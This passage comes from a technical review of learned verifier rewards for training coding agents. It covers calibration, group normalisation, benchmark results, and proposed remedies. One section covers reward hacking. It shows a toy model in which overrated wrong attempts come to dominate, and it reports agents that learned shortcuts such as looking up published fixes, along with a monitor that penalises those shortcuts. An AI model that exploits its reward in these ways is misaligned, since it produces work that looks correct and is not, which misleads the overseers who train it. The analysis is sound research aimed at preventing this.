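| C | Wrong patch | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.85 | −0.58 |
| D | Unfinished | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.70 | −0.58 |

When the reward uses only tests, training discourages B, C and D equally. With the combined reward, it hardly discourages B, which the verifier scores as close to correct. D ranks above C, even though C finished, because D's score is more than 0.5 higher. This ranking may be reasonable if D ran out of turns just before completing a good fix, but it weakens the incentive to finish.

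The score lies between 0 and 1, so a failed attempt can never get a higher reward than a successful one. This protection disappears when every attempt fails. If A's patch had failed the tests too, its reward would be 0.80 and its advantage 1.31, almost as high as when it passed. The agent would learn from a group it could not have learned from using test results alone, but what it learned would depend entirely on the verifier's scores.

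Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a tiny difference in scores into a large advantage. If four wrong patches score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single passing attempt gets in a group of four when only tests determine the reward. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on visual agents, proves that this happens however small the difference is. Yao and colleagues avoid it by subtracting the mean without dividing, and by discarding groups whose patches their judge cannot tell apart.

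### Results of the training runs

Shum and colleagues trained an agent built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is also SWE-RM's base model. The training tasks came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, excluding the easiest and hardest ones, and the agent attempted each one 16 times. With a single attempt per task, the agent resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified after training with the combined reward and 51.8% after training with tests only.

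When SWE-RM's score was the only reward, the agent improved faster at first than with tests only, but its progress weakened later. Shum and colleagues attribute the fast start to the graded scores and the later weakness to errors in them. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found a similar effect with another graded reward, the share of tests passed. The agent learned faster early on than when only a full pass was rewarded, but its final level was no higher.

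The combined reward's three-point advantage amounts to 15 tasks and could be chance, since the standard error is perhaps 1.5 to 2.4 points. Shum and colleagues describe the tests-only reward as 0 or 1, which suggests it had no penalty for unfinished attempts. If so, the combined reward's penalty could account for some of the difference.

The same agents' results on four other benchmarks, in percent, point the same way:

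| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On every benchmark, the agent trained with the combined reward scores 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than the agent trained with only tests as the reward. This consistency makes it more likely that the first agent really is better, but not that the method would win again, since a second training run might turn out differently.

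SWE-RM's score alone did about as well as the tests. This matters more in practice because it suggests that agents could train on tasks without tests. However, SWE-RM was trained on labelled attempts at tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, so its training data may have included correct patches for the same issues the agent was attempting. Training the agent on tasks outside the verifier's training data would better show whether the score can replace tests.

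The last row shows by far the largest effect. Shum and colleagues chose this verifier because it selected solutions about as well as a better one but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. They present the result as evidence that calibration matters. But the verifier was trained on only 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for the better one, and its data had two failures for every success instead of two successes for every failure. All 5,000 attempts came from SWE-rebench and from models other than the policy. The lower AUC means that the verifier also ranked attempts less accurately, which could explain the losses just as well as worse calibration could. Verifiers A and B differed in several of the same ways.

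A simple experiment would test whether poor calibration is the main reason training with the weak verifier goes badly. Fitting a logistic curve to the verifier's scores would correct much of the miscalibration without changing how the attempts are ranked. If training with the corrected scores still went badly, calibration would not be the main problem.

### What is wrong with the theory

Shum and colleagues also argue mathematically that calibrated scores give the right updates on average. They analyse a simple form of reinforcement learning without group averages. Each attempt has a direction, meaning the change in the model's weights that would make that attempt more likely, and the update is an average over attempts:

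`update = average of (score × direction)`

`ideal update = average of (correctness × direction)`

Correctness is 1 or 0. The paper concludes that the two updates are equal if the scores are calibrated.

An agent can learn nothing from a verifier's scores even when the verifier is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an agent writes patch X half the time and patch Y half the time, and only X is correct. Let the direction of an update be +1 if it makes X more likely and −1 if it makes Y more likely. The ideal reward is 1 for X and 0 for Y, which gives an average update of (1 × 1 + 0 × −1) / 2 = 0.5, so the agent learns to write X. A verifier that scores both patches 0.5, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated, but its average update is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × −1) / 2 = 0, so the agent learns nothing.

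The error is treating all attempts with the same score as interchangeable. Calibration makes their average correctness equal to the score, but some are right and others wrong because the agent did different things, and it needs to learn from those differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves two related results, that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's outputs similar rewards and that a more accurate reward model does not always train a policy better.

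A verifier can have a high AUC across all tasks and still have this failure. For example, if it scored every attempt with its task's success rate, its overall AUC could be high, but all the attempts in a group would get the same score, so GRPO would learn nothing from them. Within-task AUC is therefore a better guide to how useful a verifier is as a reward.

Miscalibration can make the updates less variable, although the paper states that it never can. For example, halving every score of a calibrated verifier makes the scores badly calibrated, but it also halves each contribution to the update, so the contribution's variance falls to a quarter. The paper's derivation includes a covariance term that can lower the variance, but the inequality omits it. Halving the scores does not improve training, though, because it halves the useful part of the update along with the noise.

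### What remains of the case for calibration

Group normalisation makes some calibration errors harmless. If every reward r in a group becomes a × r + b, with a above zero, the mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation is multiplied by a, so the advantages stay the same. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves this and *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms it by experiment. Shum and colleagues normalise this way in their training, so with SWE-RM's score as the only reward, halving every score or adding 0.3 to it would leave the updates unchanged. Yao and colleagues also note that shifts have no effect, so their scores need not be calibrated across tasks.

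Most real calibration errors change some scores more than others. For example, training a verifier with the wrong ratio of successes to failures multiplies its predicted odds of success by a constant. Suppose three attempts have true chances of success of 50%, 67% and 94%, and a verifier trained on one success per eight failures scores them 0.06, 0.11 and 0.50. The middle attempt's advantage would be −0.20 with the true chances but is −0.57 with these scores. The scores still rank the attempts correctly, and the best attempt still gets the only positive advantage, so this distortion is unlikely to make training collapse.

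Calibration matters more when the score is added to a test reward. Adding the same amount to every score still cancels out, but rescaling the scores changes their weight relative to the tests. In the group of four, halving the scores lowers the rewards of C and D to 0.05 and −0.15, so the unfinished attempt no longer outranks the finished one. *MO-GRPO* proves that rescaling one part of a sum can reverse preferences in this way.

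When the reward is the test result (0 or 1) plus the verifier's score, scores that are too extreme can nearly erase the difference in reward between correct and wrong patches. A wrong patch that scores 0.95 earns 0.95, almost as much as the 1.05 earned by a correct patch that scores 0.05. Such cases are rare if the verifier is calibrated, because at most one in 20 attempts that score 0.95 or higher is wrong. An overconfident verifier produces more of them.

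The absolute level of the scores can also matter in PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Li and colleagues warn that a verifier trained only on comparisons can give uncalibrated scores that destabilise PPO. In their experiment, though, the agent trained with such a verifier scored only 1.9 points below the best version.

### Other rewards that do not run tests

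Learned scores can match or beat test rewards, but not all do. Dockerless worked nearly as well as real tests as a reward for repository repair. In *BoostAPR*, PPO with a learned patch score reached 38.3% on SWE-bench Verified, while GRPO reached 36.1% from the same base model and tasks, but the two runs differed in training algorithm as well as reward.

Zhu and colleagues held the algorithm fixed. They trained two Qwen3 models on 24,000 programming-contest problems with different rewards, and averaged the results over four benchmarks:

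| Reward | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| SkyworkRM, a general reward model | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCodeRM, a reward model for code | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| Tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |

CodeScaler learned from solutions that the 8-billion-parameter model had written during an earlier training run on the same problems, labeled using the tests. Zhu and colleagues credit this data for part of CodeScaler's success. But CodeScaler helped the larger model more, even though that model wrote none of the solutions, so a close match to the policy can't be the whole explanation. CodeScaler needed no tests for the synthetic problems that brought the total to 44,000, but adding them raised the smaller model's average only to 39.6%. With SkyworkRM, training on the larger set collapsed.

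Checklists can also supply a reward. Raghavendra and colleagues used checklists to select patches, but Yao and colleagues used them to train an agent. For each training task, GPT-5.6 Sol compared past successes and failures and wrote a weighted checklist. Yao and colleagues then stopped each new attempt after 40 turns and had a judge score the unfinished work against the checklist. The agent resolved 44.5% of held-out tasks before training, 51.6% after this training, and 49.7% after training on full attempts with test rewards. Training with checklists also used about half as many tokens as training with test rewards.

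The checklists ordered pairs of attempts the same way as the tests only 60.9% of the time. An agent can evidently learn from a reward that often disagrees with the tests, perhaps because the reward encourages useful steps, such as reproducing the bug, even in attempts that fail. The method still needs tests, because GPT-5.6 Sol had to be given information about which past attempts had passed.

Simple program checks can work as rewards on short problems. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards on four models in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. For three of the models, they judged static checking, which looks for errors without running the code, to be better overall than running tests. Training on the sum of a format reward and a test reward lowered one model's score on the HumanEval benchmark from 65.2% to 47.6%. Introducing format, syntax, static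 checking and test rewards in stages limited the loss, and the best staged result was 64.6%.

### How a policy learns to exploit errors

A policy does not need to understand a verifier to exploit it. If a few attempts happen to contain something that the verifier overrates, training makes such attempts more common. Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts are correct and score 0.80, 69% are wrong and score 0.20, and 1% are wrong but score 0.95. In a simple model, each unit of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by exp(score) and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

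| Units of training | Correct | Wrong but scored 0.95 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 84% | 6% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 60% | 40% | 0.86 |
| 40 | 7% | 93% | 0.94 |

The average score rises throughout training, while the share of correct attempts rises and then collapses. This collapse would be hard to predict from measurements on the original agent, because the verifier's AUC there is 0.99 and the overrated attempts add less than 0.01 to its ECE. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the conditions under which training raises the reward but lowers correctness.

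Verifiers that accept too many wrong answers are especially vulnerable to reward hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied access-control rules, where software can compute the true reward of every answer. Training with a verifier that leaned towards acceptance lowered the true reward in every replication. This is a concern for coding agents because untrained models tend to answer YES when they judge an attempt. Using a more accurate verifier helps. In medical and scientific tasks, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rewards from a weak verifier rose far more than those from a reference panel, while rewards from a stronger verifier stayed close to the panel's.

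The clearest evidence on coding comes from the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*. Judges that scored web pages from code and screenshots led the policy to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. With test rewards on repository repairs, the policy increasingly used shortcuts, such as looking for the published fix. The Qwen Team then trained an agent with a monitor that reads the full trajectory and lowers the reward for suspected shortcuts. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

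| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a suspected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The agent trained without the monitor scores almost eight points higher when only test results are counted. However, the monitor is also used to label passes as clean, so a pass that uses a shortcut the monitor misses is counted as clean. A separate reviewer, or new tasks on which shortcuts are impossible, would give a fairer estimate of the improvement.

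Exploitation may also have affected Shum and colleagues' run with SWE-RM only. It could explain the run's weaker progress late in training, but so could the verifier judging the remaining hard tasks less accurately. Running the tests on the training attempts would help to distinguish these explanations, because exploitation would make the verifier's scores rise while the pass rate stalled or fell.

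### Proposed remedies

Some remedies keep plainly invalid attempts from earning high rewards. Zhu and colleagues give zero to code that does not parse. *PrismaCoder* (2026) gives zero to code that fails to run, and a judge then scores the rest against a checklist. Other remedies make the verifier harder to fool. The Qwen Team replaced its judge of web pages with one that operates each page in a browser and scores what happens. After that, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

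Researchers can also look for a verifier's errors before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the verifier with many deliberately varied inputs. This suits verifiers that are ordinary programs, but it can miss errors that only a later, stronger policy would reveal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* instead proposes audits that correct the updates during training. In its experiments, these audits reduced exploitation of the verifier and increased correctness.

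Another approach limits how much a learned score can change the reward set by a test result. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) found that simply blending the two made training on mathematics unstable. It instead rescaled the learned scores into a narrow band around 0 for answers the checker rejected and another around 1 for answers it accepted. On problems whose answers are hard to check, this method scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% for the checker alone and 54.6% for the reward model alone. SWE-RM's two main ranges, 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, meet at 1, so narrower bands might reduce the harm from its extreme scores.

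Partial credit from tests needs similar limits. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Terminal-RSI* that when a scheme gave reward for each check passed, failed attempts received half of all the reward. Of 4,352 attempts, 158 failed but received at least the 1 point meant for a success. Their replacement scheme keeps every failure below 1 and every success at 1 or above, which cut the failures' share of the reward to 29%.

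None of these limits helps when every attempt in a group fails, because only the learned score or the partial credit then determines how the attempts rank. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends giving extra rewards only to code that passes. That would solve this problem, but it would also give up learning from hard tasks, and such learning is a main reason for using a verifier's score.

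A penalty for moving away from the starting model can slow the model's exploitation of the verifier's errors, but it also slows useful learning and does not correct those errors. Li and colleagues used this penalty, and Shum and colleagues left it out.

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays reliable as a policy improves, so the verifier has to change too. During training, the team's AI reviewers regularly examined new attempts and added the shortcuts they found to the monitor's list. Learned verifiers also become less reliable as the policy improves, so they need newly labelled attempts. The experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so it does not show how much the updates contributed.
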